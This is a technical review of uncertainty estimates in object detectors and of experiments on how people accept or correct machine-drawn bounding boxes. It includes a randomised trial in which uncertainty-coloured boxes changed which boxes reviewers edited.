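The strongest result comes from RiO-DETRv2. Hu and colleagues ran it on the test images of DIOR-R, a collection of aerial photographs with tilted reference boxes, and kept the 114,229 detections that had the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. They averaged the entropy of each box's four edges and found a Spearman correlation of 0.782 between that average and the box error, 1 − IoU.

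Kahraman and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.4 to 0.5 between class score and IoU in the final COCO output of the detectors they tested. These figures are loosely comparable with Hu and colleagues' result, because the images and detectors differ, and because Kahraman and colleagues worked within each class while Hu and colleagues pooled all classes and sizes. If small objects have both vaguer edges and lower IoUs, pooling raises the correlation. The fairest comparison would be the correlation between class score and IoU for the same 114,229 boxes, which Hu and colleagues do not give.

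They also discarded uncertain boxes and measured the mean error of those that remained. It was 0.180 across all matched boxes and 0.049 among the 10% with the lowest entropy, which corresponds to a mean IoU of about 0.95. This is good evidence that a reviewer could skip the most certain tenth. It is weaker evidence that entropy helps a reviewer find bad boxes, since the remaining 90% must have a mean error of 0.195, only slightly higher than that of the whole set.

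A detector can be highly uncertain about a box's angle even when the box fits well. A nearly square object has no clear long side, so the detector may swap length and width and report an angle 90 degrees away from the reference while drawing almost the same box. Angle entropy was 0.515 for nearly square objects and 0.380 for elongated ones, but their mean IoUs were similar, at 0.817 and 0.822. Sorting a review queue by angle entropy would therefore put many square buildings with well-fitting boxes near the top.

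For upright boxes, *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection transformer that gives each box's centre coordinates, width and height a mean and a σ, then condenses them into one uncertainty score. Software takes the 95% interval for each of the four quantities, steps through all the intervals together to produce a series of alternative boxes, and calculates the IoU of each with the drawn box. The score is 1 minus the average of the five highest IoUs. Finer steps put those five boxes closer to the drawn box and lower the score, so it can rank boxes but its value has no fixed meaning.

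Its training raises a more serious doubt about whether σ tracks the error in the box's position. Chen and colleagues treat both the predicted box and the reference box as Gaussians, with the reference box's spread set by its width and height, and add a loss that compares the two spreads. They do not use the Gaussian loss above. They prove that the added loss falls to zero as the predicted variances approach the squared half-width and half-height of the reference box. This loss therefore pushes σ towards the object's size, whatever the error in the box's position. Any link between σ and that error has to come from the other parts of the training.

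Their test cannot settle whether that link exists. A heatmap shows lower uncertainty for boxes with a higher value of score × √IoU, but they do not report the correlation with IoU alone. A box with a score of 0.90 and an IoU of 0.50 has a value of 0.64, so it falls in the same column of the heatmap as a perfectly placed box with a score of 0.64. The method raised H-DETR's AP on COCO from 48.7 to 50.1, so the estimates may be useful inside the detector even if they are a poor guide for human reviewers.

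### Rain, glare and a new city

A trained σ should be least reliable when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* therefore also measures how familiar each detection is. Each box is predicted from a query, which is a list of 256 numbers, and the paper models how these lists are distributed for correct detections in the training data. A new query in a sparse region of that distribution suggests an unfamiliar object or scene, so the software can increase σ by a limited amount.

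The test used three-dimensional boxes in street scenes. The researchers measured the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels, in percentage points. For the position of the centre, with a camera-based detector, they found:

| Test images | σ as trained | σ rescaled for each class | Rescaled, with familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
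| Artificially corrupted | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 10.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

Rescaling lost much of its benefit when conditions changed, and accounting for familiarity recovered only a little of it. Familiarity helped more with a laser-based detector on corrupted data, where the gap fell from 5.3 to 4.0. In the Singapore result, which is the most relevant to people who label images from a new place, the stated coverage was still off by more than 8 points on average.

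These figures include only detections whose centre was within 2 metres of the reference centre. If unfamiliar conditions caused the detector to place a box 3 metres away, that box counted as a false alarm and its σ was excluded. The figures therefore leave out the worst placement errors, although the test was meant to show how σ behaves as placement gets worse.

### Confident boxes that fit badly

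A reviewer needs edge uncertainty to be reliable for boxes with a high class score and a low IoU. No published test appears to examine these boxes alone. The correlation for RiO-DETRv2 includes boxes with any score and excludes those with an IoU below 0.5. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* reports that misdetections have higher uncertainty than correct detections on average, which is encouraging, but an average does not show how many misdetections have low uncertainty.

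The correlation could well be weaker among confident boxes. RiO-DETRv2 uses the spread of its edge predictions to adjust the class score, so a box with vague edges tends to lose its high score. The misplaced boxes that still score highly are more likely to have sharply predicted edges in the wrong place, like the box around half a cargo bike. Zhu and Huang found a similar weakness in predicted IoU. Edge uncertainty is more useful in a detector that doesn't adjust its class score this way, because boxes with vague edges, like the one around the half-hidden dog, can still rank at the top.

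The missing test would be simple to run on existing benchmarks. Suppose 1,000 boxes score above 0.9 and 100 of them have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75. A random tenth would contain about 10 of these misplaced boxes. If the tenth with the highest edge uncertainty, relative to box size, contained 50, a reviewer could find half of the misplaced boxes by checking 100 boxes. If it contained only 15, the uncertainty estimates would hardly be worth displaying. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues showed reviewers such estimates in their trial, but how much a display can help depends first on how many misplaced boxes the estimates pick out. That would have to be measured on images unlike the training set as well as on familiar ones.

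## Perception experiments: which misplaced boxes people notice

Several research groups have shown people boxes of known IoU and recorded which ones they accepted. People reliably rejected boxes that hardly touched the object, at least once they understood the task. They rejected loose boxes much less reliably, and in some experiments they probably noticed the looseness and did not mind it. None of the tasks described here included a class score or let people move an edge, so the results only show how people judge the box alone.

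### Accepting or rejecting a box at a set threshold

Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, had five annotators at the University of Edinburgh check boxes that a detector had drawn on PASCAL VOC photographs. The annotators first studied examples that explained IoU. A full-screen program then showed them one box after another for the same class, and they pressed one of two keys to indicate whether they thought the IoU was at least 0.5. They did not see the reference box.

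All five participants judged the easy cases alike, those with an IoU below 0.25 or above 0.75. They differed on boxes with an IoU around 0.5, which one tended to reject and two accepted more often. A judgement took 1.6 seconds on average but 2.2 seconds near the threshold.

Papadopoulos and colleagues report 14.8% incorrect "yes" judgements and 8.5% incorrect "no" judgements, and conclude that people are slightly more lenient than the 0.5 rule. They do not say what these percentages are shares of, so the error rate among accepted boxes is unclear. Suppose 700 of 1,000 boxes reach the threshold and 300 do not. If annotators wrongly accept 14.8% of the 300 and wrongly reject 8.5% of the 700, about 44 of the 685 accepted boxes (6.5%) are bad. If 14.8% is instead the share of accepted boxes that are bad, the error rate is more than twice as high.

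Objects that covered less than 10% of the image accounted for 48% of the mistakes. Papadopoulos and colleagues report a strong link between mistakes and object size, but the 48% alone cannot show one, because it depends on how many of the objects were that small. The figure also combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

In a second task, the annotators had to say what was wrong with a bad box: whether it covered only part of the object, contained the object and some background, had both faults or missed the object completely. This took 2.4 seconds per box. In a simulation with perfect answers, the extra information led to correct boxes after fewer checks. With real annotators, the task took longer and produced slightly fewer correct boxes. After 7.7 hours of work, 81% of images had a correct box, compared with 83% after 5.8 hours of yes-or-no answers.

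Russakovsky, Li and Fei-Fei, in *Best of both worlds*, set up a similar check on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid crowd work. They remark that training people to distinguish a box with an IoU of 0.3 from one with 0.5 is "surprisingly difficult". They illustrate this with pictures but give no error rate for it, so it is an observation from designing the task, not a measured result. The training is difficult partly because simple rules of thumb fail. For example, workers told to check that the object fills more than half of the box will be confused by a corkscrew, which fills very little of even a perfect box.

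Russakovsky and colleagues chose a target IoU of 0.7 and asked workers whether each box was tight around an object of the named class. Workers accepted 77% of the good boxes and rejected 93% of the bad ones. They were therefore more likely to reject a good box than to accept a bad one, the opposite of what happened in Edinburgh. The higher target and the word "tight" may have made them stricter, in which case leniency depends a good deal on the instructions. The 93% is a single rate for all bad boxes, so it may also largely reflect boxes that were far off.

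The same study offers some indirect support for a claim by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues that people spot a wrong class more easily than a misplaced box. When asked whether an image contained an object of a given class, workers answered correctly in 87% of cases where it did and 98% where it did not. These figures are 10 and 5 points higher than those for the box question. The comparison is loose because no one had to find a wrong label on a box, and because the box question also involved the class.

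### Training annotators with feedback

The largest use of this kind of checking was in Open Images, Google's collection of 9.2 million photographs. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) reports that annotators produced about 1.5 million of its boxes by accepting or rejecting a detector's proposals. They were to imagine a perfect box, the smallest one containing all visible parts of the object, and accept a proposal if its IoU with that box was above 0.7.

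The annotators trained in rounds of 360 boxes, drawn on PASCAL VOC images with known correct answers. After every nine boxes, the software showed them which ones they had judged wrongly and why, along with the actual overlap.

In the first round, annotators accepted 15% of the boxes that had almost no overlap with the object, compared with 5% to 15% of the boxes with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.6. A box that misses its object is hard to overlook, so many of these early mistakes probably came from carelessness or from misunderstanding the task. By the third round, annotators accepted fewer than 4% of the boxes between 0.3 and 0.6 and 98% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, up from 95%. Four in five annotators then qualified, and the others needed one more round.

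No comparison group practised without feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Annotators may also take more care when they know software is grading every answer.

During training, Kuznetsova and colleagues ignored annotators' answers on boxes with an IoU between 0.6 and 0.8, which they considered too difficult to judge. They say this relaxed the annotators and let them concentrate on clearer cases. This was a sensible way to teach, but the omitted range matters in practice because it contains the acceptance threshold of 0.7 and, judging by the calibration figures for Faster R-CNN, many misplaced boxes.

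To check how accurate the accepted boxes were, annotators redrew 1% of them by hand without seeing the originals. The accepted and redrawn boxes had an average IoU of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for boxes that two people drew by hand around the same object. If all of the disagreement were a sideways shift, these values would correspond to shifts of 13% and 7% of the box's width, so the accepted boxes were off by nearly twice as much as two people's boxes differed from each other.

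Kuznetsova and colleagues then trained one detector on the accepted boxes and another on the redrawn ones. The two detectors' scores differed by less than 0.001, and the team concluded that the accepted boxes make perfectly useful training data. However, they used a variant of the PASCAL VOC score, which traditionally applies an IoU threshold of 0.5 and can easily miss differences in how tightly the detectors draw boxes. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that annotators' mistakes, most of them on borderline boxes, hardly affected the final detector's AP. Neither result shows that such mistakes would be harmless for a detector that has to place boxes precisely.

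### Too large, too small or missing one end

People tolerate some errors even more when they have no threshold to apply. Strafforello and colleagues took photographs from COCO, highlighted one object in each, and enlarged or shrank its reference box around the centre until the IoU was 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They asked people whether they accepted the box.

At equal IoU, the edges of an oversized box are further from the object than those of an undersized one. For an object of 100 by 100 pixels, the boxes and the results were as follows:

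| IoU | Oversized box | Undersized box | Accepted by a clear majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 105 pixels wide, each edge 3 too far out | 95 pixels wide, each edge 3 too far in | Both |
| 0.7 | 120 pixels wide, each edge 10 too far out | 84 pixels wide, each edge 8 too far in | Both, the oversized box more often |
| 0.5 | 141 pixels wide, each edge 21 too far out | 71 pixels wide, each edge 15 too far in | The oversized box; the undersized one only on large objects |
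| 0.3 | 183 pixels wide, each edge 41 too far out | 55 pixels wide, each edge 23 too far in | Only the oversized box |

Most people accepted the oversized box even at an IoU of 0.3, where it covers more than three times the area of the object. They were less willing to accept an undersized box, which cut into the object, although its edges were closer to the right place. They accepted undersized boxes less often as objects got smaller. Another group, asked to choose between the two, also preferred the oversized box at every IoU from 0.3 to 0.7, but many had no preference at 0.9.

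In two further surveys, the box covered only one end of the object and had an IoU of 0.5. According to the formula in *What humans consider good object detection* (Rajasekar, 2021), the thesis behind the study, such a box lies inside the reference box and covers half of it. For objects with a distinct front, such as cats, a clear majority accepted a box around the front half but not one around the back half. For symmetrical objects, such as keyboards, a majority accepted either half. A box that contains a dog's head but ends at its shoulders could therefore be accepted.

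These results depend heavily on the question. Rajasekar records that the survey asked whether the box was "sufficient to identify" the object. A person can see that a box is almost twice as wide as a cat and still answer, correctly, that it identifies the cat. Someone preparing tight training boxes ought to apply a stricter standard. The survey results are a guide to reviewers' behaviour only if reviewers use the same loose standard, as they might when their instructions don't specify a tolerance.

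The participants were members of research groups and acquaintances of the researchers, and 62 of them took the survey on accepting oversized and undersized boxes. Rajasekar treats each person's repeated answers as independent, which gives 248 answers for each combination of object size, box size and IoU. Answers from one person tend to agree, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the differences are. The preference for oversized boxes is consistent enough to hold despite this problem. People accepted undersized boxes more often on medium-sized objects at an IoU of 0.9, but this isolated exception may be due to chance.

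### Leniency towards small objects

In the experiments so far, people judged each box without seeing the reference box. In *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023) showed people both, with the reference box in green and a randomly placed box in red. Their 75 participants gave more than 3,000 ratings, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

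At equal IoU, people gave higher ratings to boxes around small objects. On a small object, an IoU of 0.5 means an error of only a few pixels, and people apparently respond partly to the distance in pixels. They could see the correct box, so uncertainty about the object's outline cannot explain their leniency.

Le Jeune and Mokraoui devised an adjusted IoU that follows the ratings more closely:

adjusted IoU = IoU^*p*, where *p* = 1 − 0.2 × exp(−size/64)

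The size is the square root of the two boxes' average area, in pixels. For boxes of 16 by 16 pixels, *p* is 0.84, and an IoU of 0.50 becomes 0.56. For boxes of 200 by 200 pixels, an IoU of 0.50 stays at 0.50. By this estimate, people are only moderately more lenient towards small objects.

The adjustment raised the rank correlation with the ratings from 0.674 for ordinary IoU to 0.701. Le Jeune and Mokraoui chose the constants to fit human judgement, so the improvement could be smaller on new ratings. The 0.674 is more informative because it shows that people can rank misplaced boxes quite well when they can see the correct box, which reviewers normally can't.

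### Counting fish with misplaced boxes

Many people look at a detector's boxes while doing some other task. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the sea creatures in aquarium photographs. Each group of about 36 people saw different markings. For one group, the researchers shifted every box in a random direction until its IoU was 0.5, which for a directly sideways shift means moving the box by a third of its width. Afterwards, participants answered 12 questions about how much they trusted the system.

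| Markings on the image | Mean counting error | Mean time per image | Trust, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 s | not reported |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Boxes shifted to IoU 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 62.5 |
| Correct dots at the centres | 0.7 | 15.8 s | 57.7 |
| Dots shifted in the same way | 1.5 | 18.5 s | 63.7 |
| Correct boxes plus as many false ones | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |
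| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |

Shifting the boxes made no significant difference to counting accuracy or trust. The groups were small, so the results don't rule out a loss of trust of up to about 9 points, but that is far less than the 35 to 40 points lost when boxes were superfluous or missing. De Witte and colleagues suggest that participants counted the boxes and paid little attention to their exact position. That was reasonable for this task, because a misplaced box still adds one to the count.

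But the shifted boxes did slow people down, from 17.0 to 29.7 seconds per image. Even if each person's ten answers count as only one, the gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Oddly, times varied less than half as much in the group with shifted boxes as in the group with correct boxes, although slower groups usually vary more. Different people took part in each group, so something besides the boxes may have contributed to the delay.

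The researchers think that people had to count more carefully when the boxes were misplaced. A shifted box may lie between two fish, for example, and the viewer has to work out which one it belongs to. Dots shifted in the same way slowed people much less, which suggests that the visible edges of the boxes were part of the problem. This doesn't prove that participants recognised the boxes as wrong, and if they did, they didn't judge the system more harshly for it.

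### Overlooking an error or deciding that it is harmless

People may accept a misplaced box because they do not see the error, or because they see it and think it does not matter. A company that wants better boxes needs to know which. A written tolerance and some examples might persuade reviewers to correct errors they already see. To catch errors they overlook, reviewers would need help, such as magnified edges or a marker on the edge most likely to be wrong.

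The annotators in the Edinburgh experiment knew the rule and still accepted bad boxes, but they may have noticed the errors. Estimating an IoU is harder than noticing a gap. Around an object 100 pixels wide and high, a centred square box 149 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.45 and should fail, while one 135 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.55 and should pass. Both boxes are plainly loose, so an annotator who accepts the wider one has probably misjudged the ratio of areas and may have clearly seen the gap of about 25 pixels on every side.

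For large errors, tolerance is the more convincing explanation. People accepted boxes that covered three times the area of the object, and they were lenient towards small objects even when the correct box was on the screen. The quick progress of the Open Images annotators also fits, because three rounds of practice cannot have improved their eyesight. They may, however, have learned what to look for as well as how strict to be.

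People are more likely to overlook small errors. At an IoU of 0.9, the edges in the example above are 3 pixels off, and Strafforello and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear preference to how similar the two boxes look. Such a box rarely needs correcting. The important uncertainty is whether people notice errors at IoUs of about 0.6 to 0.8, which can be large enough to matter but small enough to miss. Kuznetsova and colleagues left this range out of their training, and the other experiments did not ask people whether they had seen the error.

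A simple experiment could test whether people fail to see box errors or see them and tolerate them. One group would mark every box edge that is not on the edge of the object. Another group would look at the same boxes and decide which ones need correction before training. Errors that the first group marks but the second accepts are ones people tolerate, while errors that neither group flags are ones people do not see.

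### Which errors get through

Trained annotators catch most boxes that barely overlap the object, and people also tend to reject boxes that cut off the part that identifies the object. They often accept boxes that are too large, and they tolerate more error when the object is small. Near the acceptance threshold, whether a box is accepted depends partly on who checks it.

People don't catch the errors that detectors typically make with high confidence. Most of the loose, high-scoring face boxes in Zhang's study had an IoU between 0.7 and 0.8, so any of these that needed correction fell in the range that the Open Images training designers considered too hard to judge.

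Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes with the right class, of which 600 have an IoU above 0.8, 300 between 0.6 and 0.8, and 100 between 0.3 and 0.6. Annotators as good as those who finished the Open Images training would accept about 588 of the best boxes and at most 4 of the worst. If they accepted half of the 300 in between, a fifth of all accepted boxes would have an IoU between 0.6 and 0.8.

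## A randomised trial of people correcting machine-drawn boxes

Participants in the perception experiments could only judge boxes, but in a trial from May 2026, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues had 120 people correct a detector's boxes by moving the edges. Half saw plain boxes, and the other half saw boxes coloured by how uncertain the detector was about their edges. The colours clearly changed which boxes people edited. They also seem to have made the corrected boxes slightly more accurate, although the size of that gain is uncertain.

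### How the trial worked

The trial images came from the validation split of KITTI, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. The detector was a version of EfficientDet-D0, a small general-purpose design, that draws each box and estimates a standard deviation σ for each edge. The researchers fine-tuned it on KITTI's training images.

The researchers combined the four σ values for each box into one colour. They first corrected the values with isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class and each edge. The same detector design had needed such a correction in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, where 99% of true edges lay within 1σ of the drawn edge instead of the expected 68%. The researchers then divided the corrected values by the size of the box and averaged them across the four edges. This average set the colour of the box's border, from blue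 for certain to red for uncertain.

The colour is based on the average uncertainty of the four edges, so it doesn't show which edge is uncertain. A box with relative uncertainties of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.18 gets the same colour as one with 0.06 on every side. The researchers suggest colouring each edge separately in future versions.

They also averaged the uncertainty over all boxes in each image and used the result to divide the validation images into three equal groups: easy, medium and difficult. A "difficult" image is therefore one where the detector's average uncertainty about the box edges was high, and people may not find it hard.

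The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and needed no labelling experience. After being randomly assigned to a group, they read instructions, answered questions about the task and practised on two images. To continue, they had to raise the mean IoU on the second practice image from 87.5% to at least 90% within two attempts. Each person then corrected 15 images, five from each difficulty level, for a total of 1,800 image reviews. Participants earned £2.50 plus a bonus of up to £1 for accuracy.

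The code repository, *MUHA* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), lists a different mix, with five medium and ten difficult images per person. The published results fit the even split, since they include easy images as well as 1,200 reviews of medium and difficult ones.

People who saw coloured boxes also received an explanation of the colour scale and advice to pay particular attention to uncertain boxes while still checking all of them. The trial therefore tested the colours and this advice together. People took the practice test after being randomly assigned to a group, so the groups would be less comparable if one version of the interface made the test easier to pass.

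Both groups were paid for accuracy and told to fit boxes tightly, so they had more reason to move edges than many reviewers do. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), volunteers checked machine-drawn boxes on images of Indian traffic. They adjusted a box in only about 1.64% of the annotations and deleted one in 6.74%. Nobody knows how many of those boxes needed adjusting, but people with the trial's pay and instructions would probably make more corrections than volunteers.

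### New reference boxes for 97 images

KITTI's own labels were too imprecise to grade the participants' work, so three of the researchers relabelled all 97 images used in the trial. They started with 566 boxes, removed 41 and added 430, for a total of 955. They also adjusted 494 of the 525 boxes they kept. Of the added boxes, 425 were for cars, most of them far away, largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

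A box counted as kept if its IoU with a new box was above 0.5. If a researcher moved a badly misplaced box so far that the IoU was 0.5 or lower, the move would count as one removal and one addition. Some of the 41 removals may therefore be misplaced boxes rather than labels for objects that weren't there.

In a separate project, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel KITTI from scratch. The number of objects in the validation split rose from 8,008 to 13,797, an increase of 72%, close to the 69% increase in the trial images. Most of the omissions were deliberate, because KITTI leaves objects unlabelled in areas it marks as "don't care". Of the 5,339 objects that Penquitt and colleagues counted as missing from the validation labels, 3,622 lay in such areas.

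The added boxes had little influence on the main result, which covers only objects that the detector had already found. The adjusted boxes matter more, but they call for caution for two reasons. First, the paper describes three researchers independently relabelling all 97 images, but on the project page Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues say that each researcher relabelled a third. If so, the reference boxes in each image reflect one person's judgement. Second, the participants' boxes already agreed with the researchers' slightly more closely than two people's boxes agree in Open Images (0.87), so some of the remaining difference may reflect personal habits in drawing boxes.

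The researchers also relabelled the images in the same tool that the participants used. If they started from the detector's boxes, they may have left many acceptable ones unchanged. Participants who also left those boxes unchanged would then score better against the new reference. People who saw coloured boxes left them unchanged more often when the border was blue, so the colours could look more helpful than they were.

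### Accuracy and speed

The researchers measured the IoU of each box with its new reference box, then averaged the results:

| Boxes | Mean IoU | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI's original labels | 84.7% | not applicable |
| Detector's boxes | 86.9% | not applicable |
| After review, plain boxes | 88.28% | 26.69 s |
| After review, coloured boxes | 88.98% | 24.76 s |

The detector's boxes fitted better than the kind of labels it was trained on. This can happen because random errors in thousands of labels partly cancel out during training, but a reference biased towards the detector's boxes would produce the same result.

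The colours were associated with a gain of 0.70 percentage points over plain review. Plain review added only 1.38 points, so the improvement was about half as large again with colours. The difference is still small in absolute terms. If every error were a sideways shift, the average box on a car 100 pixels wide would be 7.0 pixels off before review, 6.2 after plain review and 5.8 after review with colours.

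A small change in the average can also come from larger changes to a few boxes. There were about six machine-drawn boxes per image, so improving one by 4 points and leaving the others alone would raise the mean by about 0.70 points. So the average doesn't show how many seriously misplaced boxes people repaired.

Dividing the gain by the standard deviation between participants gives an effect size, Cohen's *d*, of 0.40. If results in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with coloured boxes would do better than one with plain boxes about 61% of the time. People with coloured boxes also took 7.2% less time, an effect size of 0.31.

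The main tests were one-tailed, meaning that only differences in the predicted direction counted as evidence. They gave *p* = 0.015 for quality and *p* = 0.045 for speed, half of what two-tailed tests would give. A one-tailed test makes sense if a result in the opposite direction would not matter, but colours could plausibly have distracted people or slowed them down. The researchers also fitted models with two-tailed tests, which gave *p* = 0.030 for quality and *p* = 0.086 for speed. In these models, only the gain in quality is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

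Each person saw a random selection of images, so one group could by chance have received images on which the detector had already done better. When the researchers adjusted for the initial IoU of the detector's boxes, the estimated gain fell from 0.70 to 0.40 points and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.136).

The paper attributes the drop in the estimated effect to easy images, on which the colours help little. This is unconvincing because both groups reviewed easy images. In a randomised trial, adjusting for a starting value changes the estimated effect mainly when the groups differ in that value. The drop therefore suggests that the group with colours happened to start with slightly better boxes. If so, the adjusted estimate of 0.40 points is the better one, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9.

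The results also differed between the difficulty levels. The effect sizes in the table all favour the coloured boxes, and the *p*-values are one-tailed:

| Images | Quality: effect size | *p* | Speed: effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.14 | 0.227 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.064 |
| Difficult | 0.29 | 0.055 | 0.39 | 0.018 |

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues conclude that the benefits grow with image difficulty. The time savings fit this conclusion, at about 2.0 seconds on medium images and 2.8 on difficult ones, but quality improved most on medium images. A significant result at one difficulty level and a non-significant one at another also do not prove that the effects differ, because showing a difference would require comparing them directly.

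For medium and difficult images combined, the quality gain was 0.87 points before adjusting for the detector's initial IoU and 0.55 after, and remained significant (*p* = 0.040, two-tailed). This is reasonable evidence that the colours help when an image contains uncertain boxes. It would be stronger if a second trial had found the same result, because this result depends on leaving out a third of the data.

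The colours do not seem to have made the work more tiring. The average rating on a six-point scale of mental effort was 3.02 with colours and 3.23 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Which boxes people edited

The clearest evidence comes from individual boxes. Software matched each of the detector's boxes to one in the participant's work and compared the two. A box counted as edited if the change lowered the IoU between the two versions by more than 1%. On a box 100 pixels wide, moving one side by just over a pixel is enough. Changes that made a box worse also counted.

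The researchers then modelled the odds of an edit, which are the probability that a person edits a box divided by the probability that the person leaves it alone. The model covered 10,574 box reviews and allowed for the fact that decisions by the same person tend to be alike. It has the form

log(odds of an edit) = *a* + *b* × log(uncertainty)

with separate values of *a* and *b* for the two groups. For plain boxes, the slope *b* was −0.45, so people edited uncertain boxes less often than certain ones. The colours raised the slope by 0.736, to +0.286. The change in slope was highly significant (*p* < 0.001).

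If the logarithm of the uncertainty is natural, doubling the uncertainty multiplies the odds that a person edits a box by 2^−0.45, or about 0.73, for plain boxes and by 2^0.286, or about 1.22, for coloured ones. If people edited half of the boxes of either kind at some level of uncertainty, they would edit 42% of plain boxes and 55% of coloured ones at twice that level.

The groups also differed in how often they edited the more certain boxes. At the point where the logarithm is zero, which the researchers treat as low uncertainty, the odds of an edit were only 0.42 times as high with colours as without. The following example assumes that people edit 50% of plain boxes at that level and calculates the other values from the model:

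| Uncertainty | Plain boxes edited | Coloured boxes edited |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 50% | 30% |
| 3.2 times as high | 37% | 37% |
| 10 times as high | 26% | 45% |

The colours shifted people's effort from boxes marked certain to boxes marked uncertain. This is consistent with the small gains in both quality and speed, because people could save time on boxes that already fitted well and spend some of it on the others.

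### Why people left uncertain boxes alone

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues conclude that reviewers without guidance neglect the boxes that most need correction. The random assignment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the coloured interface, including the advice, changed which boxes people chose. It does not establish what caused the slope of −0.45 for plain boxes, because the trial did not randomise the boxes' uncertainty, and uncertain boxes differ from certain ones in other ways.

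One of these is size. Because the researchers divided σ by the size of the box, the same σ counts five times as much for a distant car 30 pixels wide as for a nearby car 150 pixels wide. With the slope for plain boxes, this fivefold difference in uncertainty corresponds to about half the odds of an edit for the distant car. People could produce the same pattern by paying more attention to large, nearby cars, without reacting to the accuracy of the boxes. They may also have noticed errors more easily on large cars, because a box that is off by 7% of its width is off by about 10 pixels on the nearby car and about 2 on the distant one.

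The definition of an edit does not explain this pattern. A small movement is more likely to exceed the 1% limit on a small box than on a large one, so the definition should increase the number of recorded edits to small boxes.

Reviewers may also have left boxes alone because the objects' edges were hidden. If a parked van covers the rear of a car, neither the detector nor the reviewer can be sure where the car ends, so leaving the box alone can be sensible. The recalibration used in the trial may strengthen the link between hidden edges and high uncertainty. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* reports that, on another driving dataset, the same recalibration widened the gap in average uncertainty between visible and hidden objects from 34% to 40%.

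But people with coloured boxes did edit the uncertain ones more often, so hidden edges cannot have made correction seem pointless in every case. The higher average IoU suggests that at least some of these edits improved the boxes. People might still have done as well without the detector's uncertainty if somebody had told them to check small boxes. A trial could test this by giving a third group boxes coloured by size alone.

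Researchers could answer some of these questions without recruiting new participants. The repository contains the box-level results, the detector's output and the relabelled boxes, so they could add size, occlusion and initial IoU to the model. If people still edited uncertain boxes less often than certain boxes of the same size and fit, neglect would be a much more convincing explanation.

The trial provides even less evidence on whether a high class score leads people to neglect a box. Neither group could correct the classes, and the researchers did not vary the scores. Small and hidden objects often get low class scores as well as high edge uncertainty, so many boxes people left alone may have had low scores. To test the effect of the score, researchers could show three groups the same misplaced box, with a score of 0.95 for the first group, 0.55 for the second and no score for the third.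 If people corrected the box less often when they saw 0.95, the score would be contributing to the neglect.

### When a misplaced box is marked as certain

A blue border can discourage people from checking a box that needs correction. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that editing blue boxes less often is rational if the uncertainty estimates are accurate. If the estimates are inaccurate, it is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

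The trial shows no overall harm of this kind. On easy images, which have the lowest average uncertainty, people with colours did at least as well as those without. However, the conditions favoured the colours. The detector had trained on similar street scenes, and *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* fits its recalibration on the KITTI validation set, which also supplied the trial's images. If the researchers did the same for the trial, the colours were probably more accurate than they would be on images from a new city.

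Confidently misplaced boxes are the most dangerous. The box around half a cargo bike would be blue because its σ is misleadingly low, so a reviewer would have less reason to check it than if the boxes had no colours.

Whether the colours help therefore depends on how many misplaced boxes they mark as uncertain. Suppose a set of images contains 100 misplaced boxes, and people correct 40% of them when all boxes are plain. With colours, they correct 60% of the red ones and 25% of the blue ones. If 60 of the boxes are red and 40 are blue, they correct 46, which is 6 more than with plain boxes. If the detector moves to an unfamiliar place and only 30 are red, they correct about 35, fewer than with plain boxes. With these invented rates, the colours help only if they mark at least 43 of the 100 misplaced boxes in red.

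Doctors who correct machine-drawn outlines of organs show similar behaviour. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, asked four experienced oncologists to correct outlines of the prostate and rectum in scans of 35 patients. At least four weeks later, the oncologists corrected the same original outlines again, this time with a colour map of the network's uncertainty, measured by how much ten versions of it disagreed. In the areas of lowest uncertainty, they changed 50% fewer voxels (the small volume elements of a scan) than they had without the map. The three oncologists who measured their time worked 14% to 33% faster with it.

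The map always came second, so practice may explain some of the time saved and some of the missing edits. Rogowski and colleagues also had no independent record of the correct outlines, so it is unclear whether the skipped edits were needed. The oncologists' comments included a concern that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to make changes outside the coloured areas.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues propose three safeguards. Engineers should thoroughly test the calibration of the uncertainty estimates, and keep testing it as they retrain the detector. The interface should regularly show people some low-uncertainty boxes to check. Managers should track how often reviewers correct such boxes, because a change could mean the calibration has drifted.

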